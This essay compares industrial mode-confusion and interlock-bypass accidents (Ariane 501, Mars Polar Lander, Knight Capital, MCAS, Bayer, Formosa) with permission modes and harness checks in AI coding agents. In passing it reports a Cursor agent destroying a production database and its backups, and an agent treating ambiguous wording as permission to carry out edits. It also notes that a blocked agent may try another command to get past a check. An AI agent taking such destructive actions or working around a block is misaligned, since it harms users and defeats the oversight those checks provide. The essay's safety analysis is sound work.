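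A new key can also create the same conflict somewhere else. Cursor lets users choose Ctrl+Enter or Cmd+Enter to send messages. When a user typed the word "plan", Cursor suggested trying plan mode, and while the suggestion was showing, the same key switched to plan mode instead of sending the message. In April 2026, a user complained in *The shortcut for Play Mode conflicts with the Submit shortcut* that this had wasted many requests. Cursor replied that it had fixed the bug. A reply in another thread, *"Submit with CMD+Enter" blocked by "Try Plan Mode" suggestion*, had recommended pressing the key twice. The mistake led to a stricter mode, so users lost time rather than files, but as in the Claude Code example, a prompt that the user did not ask for changed what a key would do just before she pressed it.

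### Whether an agent has few enough states

These methods need a finite list of states, and a language model has no usable one. Its next output depends on the whole conversation, and no analyst could enumerate all possible conversations.

However, the harness, which controls permissions, does have such a list. Its state consists of a mode, some settings and a few counters. For example, the two counts that pause Claude Code's auto mode have at most 60 combinations (three values for blocks in a row and 20 for blocks in total). Six modes and 20 yes-or-no settings give 6 × 2²⁰, or about 6.3 million states. A quarter of a century ago, Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine.

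The analyst can then treat the language model as a source of events that may arrive at any time and in any order. Rushby treated the aircraft this way. His description allowed it to reach an altitude before coming near that altitude, which is physically impossible. If the search finds no disagreement, the extra sequences don't affect the result, because the search has also covered everything the real system can do. If it finds a disagreement that depends on an impossible sequence, the analyst adds the missing constraint and searches again.

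This reply works only where code decides the transitions. In March 2026 a Cursor user reported in *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* that he had asked for a change to the plan and the agent had taken his words as an instruction to carry out the plan. One suggested fix was to block edits in plan mode until the user clicked the "Build" button, so that a misread message could not start them. Without such a block, the analyst has to assume that any message might start the edits, and the search will report a disagreement almost at once. That result is correct, and it is useful because it identifies a limit that is stated in words but not enforced by code.

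The description also has to be updated as the product changes. *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) covers an August release that fixed problems with permission prompts, and Ishikawa retested Shift+Tab at the prompt for his review. A vendor could generate the state machine from the harness's code and run the search before each release. Outsiders have to rebuild it from documentation, which may be out of date or incomplete.

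Rushby also suggested that an airline could run a pilot's mental model of one aircraft against another aircraft, to find what conversion training should cover. The idea fits agents well, since running a Claude Code user's mental model against Codex would show what she has to relearn when she switches.

### What a state search misses

A search can show that a design allows mode confusion, but it cannot estimate how many people will experience it. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that formal verification proves properties of a model of the system. If the user model is wrong, finding no problems offers little reassurance. Users of coding agents share no training course on which a vendor could base a user model, so the vendor would do well to test several, including one based on how a competitor's product works.

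The models also leave out attention. Rushby did add a forgetful pilot, who at random moments misremembers whether the capture is armed. His repaired design produced no surprises when a light showed the true state and the pilot looked at it before every action. But the 747-400 pilots whose eye movements researchers recorded often did not look, and some looked without acting on what they saw. Researchers therefore still need to run the experiments on pilots and developers, even after proving that two modes have different labels. Rushby regarded model checking as a supplement to such experiments, able to find some problems earlier and more cheaply.

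With an AI agent, a state search works well for two parts of mode awareness, identifying the mode and predicting its changes. It helps much less with predicting what the agent will do within a mode. An autopilot in vertical speed mode holds a vertical speed, but an agent in auto mode may issue any command that its classifier allows. A user can therefore predict every mode change correctly and still have little idea what the agent will do next.

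Leveson's later work has a broader scope. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023), by Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, including Leveson, adapts a general hazard analysis method to look for cases where an inaccurate mental model leads an operator to take a harmful action.

Finally, the pair (*M*, *B*) leaves out *E*, the actual setting. A user can identify the mode correctly and approve the plan she means to approve, and the agent can still empty a live database by carrying it out. To find such failures, the machine's description has to include the setting and the events that can change it without changing the mode.

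## Functions that stay active after the situation has changed

A function designed for one situation can keep running after the situation has changed, such as when a rocket lifts off, a car leaves the motorway or a meeting ends. For several such failures, official investigators have shown what switched the function on, what should have switched it off and which assumption failed.

### Ariane 501: a leftover function

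On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a software routine that served no purpose after liftoff.

The routine belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, this system aligns itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, a method that assumes the rocket is standing still. On the older Ariane 4, alignment took 45 minutes or more, so repeating it after a halt in the last seconds of a countdown could make the team miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control and proved useful once,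 in 1989.

Ariane 5 did not need the feature because its launch preparation was different. The project kept it so that the two rockets would share software, presumably because nobody wanted to change code that worked. On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before the ignition command and lift-off came about 7 seconds after it, so the routine ran for the first 40 seconds of flight.

During those seconds it treated the rocket's own motion as sensor error. One of the values it calculated rose with horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster than on Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The programmers had found seven variables that might cause such an error, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had reasoned that the other three were physically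 limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of this variable on Ariane 4, but the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification.

The overflow need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error because its designers expected random hardware faults, which a healthy backup can cover. But the backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data, causing the engine nozzles to swing as far as they could go. The shutdown rule was therefore also used outside the conditions it was designed for, since it assumed a fault in only one unit and the design error was in both.

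The alignment should have stopped at lift-off, but only a timer could stop it. In its first recommendation, the Board called for switching alignment off at lift-off and said more generally that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". It also found that a ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault.

### Mars Polar Lander: a stored signal

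NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting on 3 December 1999, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere, and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses "little doubt" that the descent engines shut down too early. JPL's review board could not rule out other causes because the lander sent no data during the descent.

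The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The report's software chapter, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, explains how these sensors could stop the engines in mid-air:

1. The software began reading the sensors several minutes before landing, to keep the computer's workload steady. It took a reading every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.
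2. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs unfolded. The jolt could make a sensor signal contact for 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings.
3. The signal ended, but the software kept the recorded touchdown.
4. At 40 metres, the software checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that were signalling contact at that moment. None was, so all three passed.
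5. The software now had permission to stop the engines, a healthy sensor and a recorded touchdown. It shut the engines down.

The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity (about 3.7 metres per second squared) would have increased its speed to roughly 22 metres per second over the remaining 40 metres (√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 21.6).

The engineers knew about the false signals. The system requirements prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but the software requirements omitted this rule. Engineers corrected the problem for the next lander by adding a single line of code that clears the recorded touchdown.

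Several tests came close to revealing the problem. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the software running, but faulty wiring kept the signals from reaching it. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat that part of the test. Before the landing, another team listed an early touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. An engineer discovered the flaw after the loss, while testing the next lander. The engineer pressed the touchdown button too soon, let go and saw the engines shut down anyway. Two later tests of that lander's legs in Mars-like cold support the explanation, because in each test at least one leg produced a signal longer than 20 milliseconds.

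In the earlier notation, the software's *Ê* was "on the ground" while *E* was "40 metres above the ground". The sensors were correct by then, and the error remained only in the software's memory.

### Knight Capital: a reused switch

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because an old setting activated code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

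Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One function for doing this, called Power Peg, stopped when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete, so no setting was suitable for it and *D(M)* was empty.

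In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the code, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the flag triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

The eighth server received 212 flagged orders, which led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. That was nearly 19,000 trades per order, at a cost of roughly $10 million a minute. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. The unwanted shares collected in an account that had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

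While the losses mounted, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. This was a case of mode confusion. Undoing the latest change is sensible when the earlier state is safe, but the staff evidently did not realise that the earlier state was the dangerous one. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

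Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because one trading desk kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery test. On Monday morning, the desk's system used that data to quote prices in the live market. Knight restricted the system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. The SEC criticised the response as too narrow because Knight fixed the one system without asking what else could send mistaken orders.

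### MCAS: a widened use

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at a high angle of attack, when the nose is unusually high relative to the oncoming air. If the angle became too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

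Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees. During development, the company extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the investigators' conclusions quoted by the trade site AirInsight. A mistaken activation could now move the stabiliser about four times as far. Two full activations without correction would exceed the stabiliser's 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement.

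The widened function, MCAS, still relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) explains that a single sensor failed and triggered MCAS in both 737 MAX crashes. The crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

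On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but using the switch also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. The captain repeatedly corrected most of the movement. After he handed over control, the first officer made shorter corrections, and the uncorrected movement accumulated until the force needed on the control column passed 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

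Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within three seconds and then trim away the remaining force. It therefore rated the failure "major", a category that did not require a second sensor. The captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, but he didn't use the trim switch until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. The previous day, a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, then cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

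Neither crew could have named the active function, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The House committee's report, quoted by AirInsight, found that the Federal Aviation Administration approved the removal of MCAS from the manual hours after approving the redesign. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to a chapter heading in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The pilots' mental model therefore did not include the state the aircraft was in. They were also used to being able to stop a 737's stabiliser from moving nose-down by pulling back on the column, but MCAS disabled this protection while it was active. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser would have worked, but a runaway is normally continuous, and MCAS kept stopping and starting.

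All three failures described earlier were present: the system's data misrepresented the aircraft's attitude, MCAS was active in an ordinary climb, and the crew did not know about it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column.

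### Driver assistance: a limit in the manual

Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of its Autopilot system, on controlled-access highways, where no traffic crosses, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that drivers would remain at risk of misusing such systems unless the systems restricted themselves to suitable conditions, and it asked manufacturers to build in that restriction.

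In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing lorry at Delray Beach, also in Florida, in much the same way. The car's driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where the system worked among the contributing causes. Tesla held that such limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

That argument depends on an attentive driver, and Tesla's cars measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. At Williston, the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes on Autopilot. The NTSB considered steering-wheel force a poor measure of attention, since a person can hold the wheel without watching the road.

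The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed its own investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It sorted 467 crashes into three groups:

| Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 211 | The car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to |
| 145 | The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet |
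| 111 | The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer |

The 145 crashes on slippery roads suggest a function active outside its operating conditions. The 111 other crashes are closer to mode confusion. Turning the wheel could cancel the automatic steering but leave cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. The crash data cannot show what each driver believed, but a driver who knew the automatic steering was off would normally have taken over.

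In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings and extra checks when a driver used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. The software could evidently distinguish these highways from other roads, but the update still did not restrict Autosteer to the roads specified in the manual. After further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to assess whether the remedy was adequate.

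In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash on a Florida road that ended at a junction, and awarded about $243 million against it. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard in new American cars and offered buyers a subscription to its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, which it also intends for city streets. This resolves the conflict with the manual by enlarging *D(M)*, but doesn't establish that the system can handle city streets. In October 2025, NHTSA had begun investigating reports that cars using the system ran red lights. Older cars still have Autosteer.

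### Meeting and voice assistants

An AI meeting assistant joins a video call, records it and sends out a transcript. In 2024 the engineer Alex Bilzerian said that one such assistant, Otter, had sent him a transcript after a call with a venture capital firm. The transcript covered the meeting and hours of the investors' private conversation after he had left, including remarks about their business that made him abandon the deal. Otter's maker replied that users control when the assistant records and with whom it shares the transcript.

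A meeting assistant that records from the start of a call to its end can record too much, because the call may continue after the meeting is over. Some people leave, and those who remain may move on to another subject without hanging up. The assistant could instead stop, or ask again for permission to record, when the person who invited it leaves. How often assistants record too much is hard to establish, because the people recorded may never see the transcript.

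American courts are considering the related question of who has to agree before a recording starts. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in California in August 2025, the plaintiff alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent, although he had no account with the company, and used such recordings to train its software. A rule that the host's consent covers everyone would make the problem of late recordings worse, because the host may already have left.

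Voice assistants can activate when nobody is speaking to them. A smart speaker listens continuously for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and sends what follows to the company's servers. The wake word is meant to show that a person wants to use the device, but other sounds can resemble it. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television programmes to popular speakers. They observed up to 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, a tenth of these lasted at least ten seconds. Television dialogue differs from conversation at home, and manufacturers have changed their software since, so the rate in homes today may be different.

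Apple agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over recordings that its assistant Siri made after false activations, and Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case a year later. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and the settlements do not establish what happened. Some speakers now recheck the wake word with a larger model on a server and stop sending audio if it was a false alarm. This shortens accidental recordings, but the server still receives the first few seconds.

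### A stand-in for the setting

In each case, the function's activation depended on something easier to measure than the setting itself.

| Case | What kept the function active | What designers took it to mean | Mode confusion as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | A 50-second timer | The rocket may still be on the ground | No |
| Mars Polar Lander | A recorded contact signal | The lander is on the ground | No |
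| Knight Capital | A flag on an order | The order belongs to the new programme | Yes |
| MCAS | One sensor's reading | The nose is too high | Yes |
| Autosteer | The driver's choice to use it | The road is suitable | In some crashes |
| Meeting assistant | An open call | The meeting is still going on | Yes, if those present think it has stopped |
| Voice assistant | A sound like the wake word | Someone is addressing the device | Yes, until someone notices |

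A stand-in of this kind is often reasonable when designers choose it. The timer suited Ariane 4, and Knight's flag would have worked if all eight servers had run the same code. The stand-in becomes dangerous when it stays the same after the setting changes, or when someone moves the function to a setting that the stand-in never reflected.

Most of these systems never checked again, and the ones that did used the wrong evidence. The Mars lander tested its sensors at 40 metres but did not test the record it was about to act on. After each reset, MCAS read the angle of attack again from the same faulty sensor. Ariane's backup computer ran the same calculation as the main one. A second check helps only if it can fail independently of the first, as when Boeing later had MCAS compare two sensors. Engineers can build an independent check into an interlock.

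A clearer mode display would have made no difference to Ariane 501 or the Mars lander, since neither had anyone aboard to read it. It might have helped at Knight, where staff needed to know which code each server was running, and on the 737 MAX, where the pilots had no name for what was happening. But even a pilot who saw "MCAS" on a display would have had to counteract it or switch it off.

An AI agent's permission state can outlast the setting it was meant for in the same way. If a developer turns on a run-everything state for work on a scratch copy and the task later leads the agent to a live database, the state stays on unless the harness checks what the agent is now connected to.

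## How plants and machines tie permissions to a measured state

Users of coding agents mostly choose the permission state themselves, regardless of what the agent is connected to. In nuclear plants, chemical plants and robot cells, what an operator may do depends largely on measurements such as temperature, pressure or whether a gate is closed. Operators sometimes bypass these restrictions, and the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) has investigated two fatal accidents in which they did so for reasons that probably seemed sensible to them.

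### Reactor modes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines six operating modes by physical conditions. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors, the model for individual plants' own rules, sets them out as follows:

| Mode | Neutron multiplication (*k*) | Power | Coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power operation | At least 0.99 | Above 5% | Any |
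| 2. Startup | At least 0.99 | 5% or less | Any |
| 3. Hot standby | Below 0.99 | – | At least 350°F (177°C) |
| 4. Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | Between 200 and 350°F |
| 5. Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | 200°F (93°C) or less |
| 6. Refuelling | – | – | – |

The number *k* is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the one before, and when *k* is 1, the chain reaction sustains itself. In refuelling mode, at least one of the bolts that hold down the reactor's lid is not fully tightened. The temperature limits can vary between plants.

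In the notation used earlier, the setting *E* determines the mode *M*. If the coolant heats past 200°F, the reactor is no longer in cold shutdown, whether or not anyone has changed a control setting. An operator can still be wrong about the mode, and an instrument can fail.

Each safety requirement lists the modes in which it applies. Before the plant enters one of them, the required equipment normally has to work and its tests have to be up to date. For example, after removing the reactor's lid, operators have to show that every control rod drops into place within a set time (2.2 seconds in the model text) before they restart the chain reaction. The entry rule never prevents a shutdown, and a plant may also enter a mode with equipment out of service if the rules would let it stay there indefinitely without that equipment, or if its staff have assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

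If equipment fails during operation, the operators have a limited time to repair it or take other specified action. If they cannot, they must move the plant to a mode that does not need the equipment. Under the general rule, they must begin within one hour of discovery and reach hot standby within 7 hours of discovery, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter that safety systems have duplicates so that a single failure cannot disable them, and that a plant should not run for long after losing a duplicate.

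An agent's permission states could have entry conditions of this kind. Before allowing changes to live data, the harness might confirm that a recent backup exists, restore a sample from it and check that the agent's account cannot delete the backup. If one of these checks later failed, the harness would return the agent to read-only access. A user could always move the agent to a stricter state without any check.

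The agents described earlier tie some permissions to a measured state. Claude Code has an entry condition for bypass mode: it will not start in that mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. Codex checks for version control, but only to recommend a starting state. Both checks happen at launch, so they do not cover an agent that later connects to something more dangerous. Claude Code also lacks the NRC's firm distinction between moves to safer and riskier states, since switching from auto mode to Manual can restore a broad allow rule.

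The comparison is weakest on measurement. Three quantities and the state of some bolts are enough to identify a reactor's mode, but no instrument can measure whether a database matters to anyone. The NRC's rules also depend heavily on trained people. For example, the time allowed for a repair normally starts when a senior licensed operator decides that a requirement is not met. A harness could start the clock itself, and the time allowed would rarely need to be hours. A hot reactor takes time to cool, but software can withdraw write access immediately, except when the agent has to finish or undo a half-completed change.

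### Rules for bypassing an interlock

Chemical plants often put their most important interlocks in a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. If the pressure in a tank passes a limit, for example, the system closes the feed valve even if the operator has commanded it to stay open. Engineers sometimes need to bypass an interlock, usually to test or repair a sensor while the plant keeps running.

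IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers these systems. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink*, a paper for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, reproduces its main rules on bypasses:

- Designers have to minimise the need for a bypass while hazards are present.
- Key locks or passwords, backed by effective management controls, have to prevent unauthorised use.
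- The plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough in the meantime.
- Operators have to know what to do before, during and after the bypass, and how long it may last.

Under the standard, the operator's display may also need to show that a bypass is active. The first edition, IEC (2003), required an alarm or an operating procedure to alert the operator to any bypass.

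The time limit comes from the risk calculation. If engineers count on an interlock to reduce a risk a hundredfold, it can be out of action for at most 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. One 72-hour bypass uses 82% of that allowance unless something else protects the plant. Seventy-two hours is a common limit. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the American version of the standard since 1994, says the reason is that a device that fails at 5.30 on a Friday afternoon can then wait for Monday's day shift.

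A plant has to define the limit, but its equipment does not have to enforce it. On enforcement, Elliott's extract includes only a note that designers can consider automatic time limits and a cap on simultaneous bypasses.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On the night of 28 August 2008, a 4,500-gallon vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two workers died, and officials advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) traces the explosion to a start-up in which staff skipped required steps and bypassed interlocks.

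The vessel broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, so that the plant could burn the waste solvent as fuel. The breakdown releases heat and speeds up as the temperature rises. Operators therefore had to start with clean, hot solvent, which diluted the methomyl, broke it down as it arrived and absorbed the heat. Interlocks were supposed to keep the feed valve closed until the solvent was hot and circulating.

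| Required before feeding methomyl | What happened on 28 August |
|---|---|
| Clean solvent fills about 30% of the vessel | Feeding began at about 4 a.m. with the vessel nearly empty |
| The solvent is circulating | The pump started at 6.14 p.m., 14 hours later |
| The solvent is at 135°C | The contents were at 60 to 65°C when the pump started |
| Tests show no more than 0.5% methomyl | Staff did not take the samples |

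Operators got into the habit of bypassing the temperature interlock because the heater was too weak. Engineers had raised the vessel's minimum temperature from 85 to 135°C and added a heater, but operators told the CSB that the heater reached only about 130°C. Some of them therefore bypassed the interlock and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool. The first methomyl to break down then released enough heat to make up the difference. The bypass required a password that operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-up so that operators could use the bypass.

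On 28 August, the same bypass was used despite a temperature gap of at least 70 degrees, with no hot solvent in the vessel. The circulation interlock was also off, because the programmers of a new control system had left it bypassed. The feed contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22% or so, but the operators thought there was little methomyl in the system so early in the start-up. A centrifuge that should have contained methomyl crystals was empty because the solvents were in the wrong proportions and the methomyl had stayed dissolved. Laboratory samples had shown this, but the staff were busy with other faults and had not reviewed the results.

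The temperature rose that evening because a reaction was getting out of control. The control-room operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed. A pressure alarm sounded at about 10.25 p.m. He suspected a blocked vent, a familiar problem on the old vessel, and sent two workers to look. The explosion eight minutes later killed them both.

The earlier bypasses had worked because operators used them only when the solvent was almost hot enough, but the control system did not enforce that condition. If engineers had temporarily lowered the limit to 125°C, operators could have continued their workaround and the interlock would still have blocked a cold start. Repairing the heater would have been even better. A team that reviewed the plant's hazards in 2005 apparently did not know about the heater, and assumed that the interlocks would be active at all times. The informal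 bypass had kept production going, which hid the fault from the people who could have had it fixed.

The password also gave little protection once a supervisor had logged in. The first edition of the IEC standard required only key locks or passwords here. The second edition adds the management controls that Bayer's start-up lacked.

### Formosa Plastics, 2004

The interlock at Formosa Plastics' factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, worked correctly on 23 April 2004, but an operator apparently mistook it for a stuck valve. The explosion that followed killed the operator and four other workers. The CSB (2007) reconstructed his actions from the positions of valves and hoses and from survivors' accounts, and calls its explanation likely.

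The factory made PVC in rows of similar reactors. The operator had been washing reactor D306 and next had to go to the lower floor to drain the water. He probably went to D310 instead, which stood in the same position in another group of four. D310 was in the middle of a reaction, at about 70 pounds per square inch. An interlock kept its bottom valve closed whenever the pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch.

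If the operator believed he was at reactor D306, he would have thought it was full of dirty water and had a valve that would not open. The control panel showed the reactor's number and valve positions, but the reactor's status was available only upstairs, and operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios. He apparently connected an emergency air hose that could open the valve directly, and about 15,000 pounds of flammable vinyl chloride escaped.

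The hose was there so that operators could override the interlock in an emergency. If a reactor overheated, they could relieve the pressure by connecting it to an empty reactor, but they had to open the bottom valve to do so, and the interlock would hold that valve closed because the pressure was high. The rules required a supervisor's permission to use the hose but not his presence. After Formosa bought the factory in 2002 and removed the group leaders, one shift supervisor covered the whole plant.

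No display showed that someone had bypassed the interlock. The other operators probably assumed that equipment had failed, and they stayed to reduce the pressure when they should have left.

The factory had received several warnings. In 1992 a hazard review recommended replacing the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key. In February 2004 another operator used the hose without permission and emptied the wrong reactor. Managers set a 1 April deadline for a new design, but the staff could not agree on what the design should be.

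A 2005 incident at Formosa's Delaware City factory showed that locks alone would not have solved the problem. Each reactor's bottom valve had two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other. The control-room operator approved draining a reactor and handed over the second key without checking which reactor's valve the keys would open, and the cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor.

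The two accidents need different remedies. Bayer's operators knew the vessel was too cool but thought this was safe, so they needed a limit they could not remove entirely. The Formosa operator probably did not know he was at a running reactor. A message beside the valve, such as "D310: reaction in progress, 70 psi", would have given him the reason for the block and a chance to notice his mistake.

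### Bypasses for agents

Under rules like the IEC's, a bypass for an agent would apply to one check on one system for a limited time. The user would have to state what protected the system during the bypass, and every screen used to monitor the session would show that the bypass was active.

Claude Code's auto mode comes close when the user overrides a block, because the approval normally covers one named action. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which gives much broader permission and can last for the rest of the session. In bypass mode, an isolated machine is supposed to provide the protection, but the harness only partly checks for one.

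Formosa's experience also suggests that block messages and approval prompts should name the server and give any evidence that it is live. Claude's agent often receives only the name of the rule that blocked it. The added details would give an agent or user who had the wrong system in mind a reason to stop. An approval should apply only to the system it names. If a colleague approves "delete the test data" without naming a database, the agent can use that permission on the wrong one, just as the cleaning operator took two keys to the wrong reactor.

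Differences in speed and staffing limit the comparison. A plant can reasonably measure a bypass in hours, but the Cursor agent that destroyed a production database and its backups took about nine seconds. For an agent, a limit on the number and target of actions would protect more than a limit on time. A developer working alone also has no supervisor to hold the key.

Unlike a valve, an agent that is blocked may try a different command, so the harness has to keep the means of bypassing a check away from the agent as well as from careless users. An agent that inherits an engineer's access is in much the same position as Bayer's operators at a screen where a supervisor had logged in.

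### Alarms that change with the plant's state

A low-flow alarm that is useful while a pump is running becomes a distraction once someone switches the pump off. The American standard ISA-18.2 therefore allows plants to change alarms automatically according to the state of the process. The control system identifies the state from measurements, such as the pump's motor current and valve position. It then applies the alarm limits and priorities engineers chose for that state, and suppresses alarms that need no response.

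Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a set time. The system keeps a list of the alarms it has hidden. State-based suppression can hide an alarm that matters if the system misidentifies the state, so engineers have to test the logic that identifies the state as carefully as they test the alarms.

At Bayer, a low temperature was normal while the solvent was warming up but dangerous once the feed valve opened. A state-based alarm could have stayed silent during the warm-up and sounded at about 4 a.m., more than 18 hours before the pressure alarm. It might not have prevented the explosion, because operators who were used to starting a few degrees too cool would have heard it at every start-up and learned to ignore it. A second alarm set at a lower temperature would have had a better chance of preventing the explosion, since it would have sounded only when the vessel was unusually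 cold.

Regulators do not rely heavily on an operator's response to an alarm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognises the European version of the international alarm standard as good practice, but in its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, a basic safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. In Anthropic's study, testers' refusals at approval prompts reduced the number of dangerous commands by a factor of only 1.16, while the classifier reduced it by a factor of 9.1. The HSE and Anthropic figures are not strictly comparable, because HSE's is for a managed alarm with a planned response, which is very different from a prompt that interrupts every routine command.

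The equivalent for an agent would be a confirmation prompt that depends on what the command would affect. Deleting a folder the agent created five minutes ago would need no prompt, but running the same command on a customer's files would bring up one that names those files. Users would see fewer prompts, and each would be more likely to deserve attention.

Claude Code ties some permissions to a measured state. Accept edits mode treats file commands differently inside and outside the project folder, and in auto mode the harness checks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it. Both checks use facts the harness can establish itself.

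Plant engineers can also review each alarm and write down what the operator should do about it. Nobody can do this for every command an agent might write. A vendor could do it for a smaller number of effects, such as deleting data, sending a message or spending money, provided the harness can recognise them.

### Mode selectors on robots and machines

An industrial robot normally works behind a fence, and opening the gate stops it. But someone has to go inside to teach it new movements, often while it is moving. Under the robot safety standard ISO 10218, that person must first switch the robot to a manual mode using a selector that locks in each position, typically with a key.

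In manual reduced-speed mode, the robot can move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. It therefore travels at most 12.5 centimetres in half a second, which gives the person a chance to step away. The robot moves only while she holds a three-position switch in its middle position. It stops if she lets go or squeezes harder, since a frightened person may do either. Turning the mode selector must not by itself start any movement. To return to automatic mode, she has to leave the cell, restore the safeguards and start the robot with a separate command.

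The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies similar principles to machines in general. Under its corrected text, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive with much the same rules on this point. If a machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, its mode selector has to do four things at once:

- disable all other operating modes;
- allow dangerous movements only while the operator holds a control;
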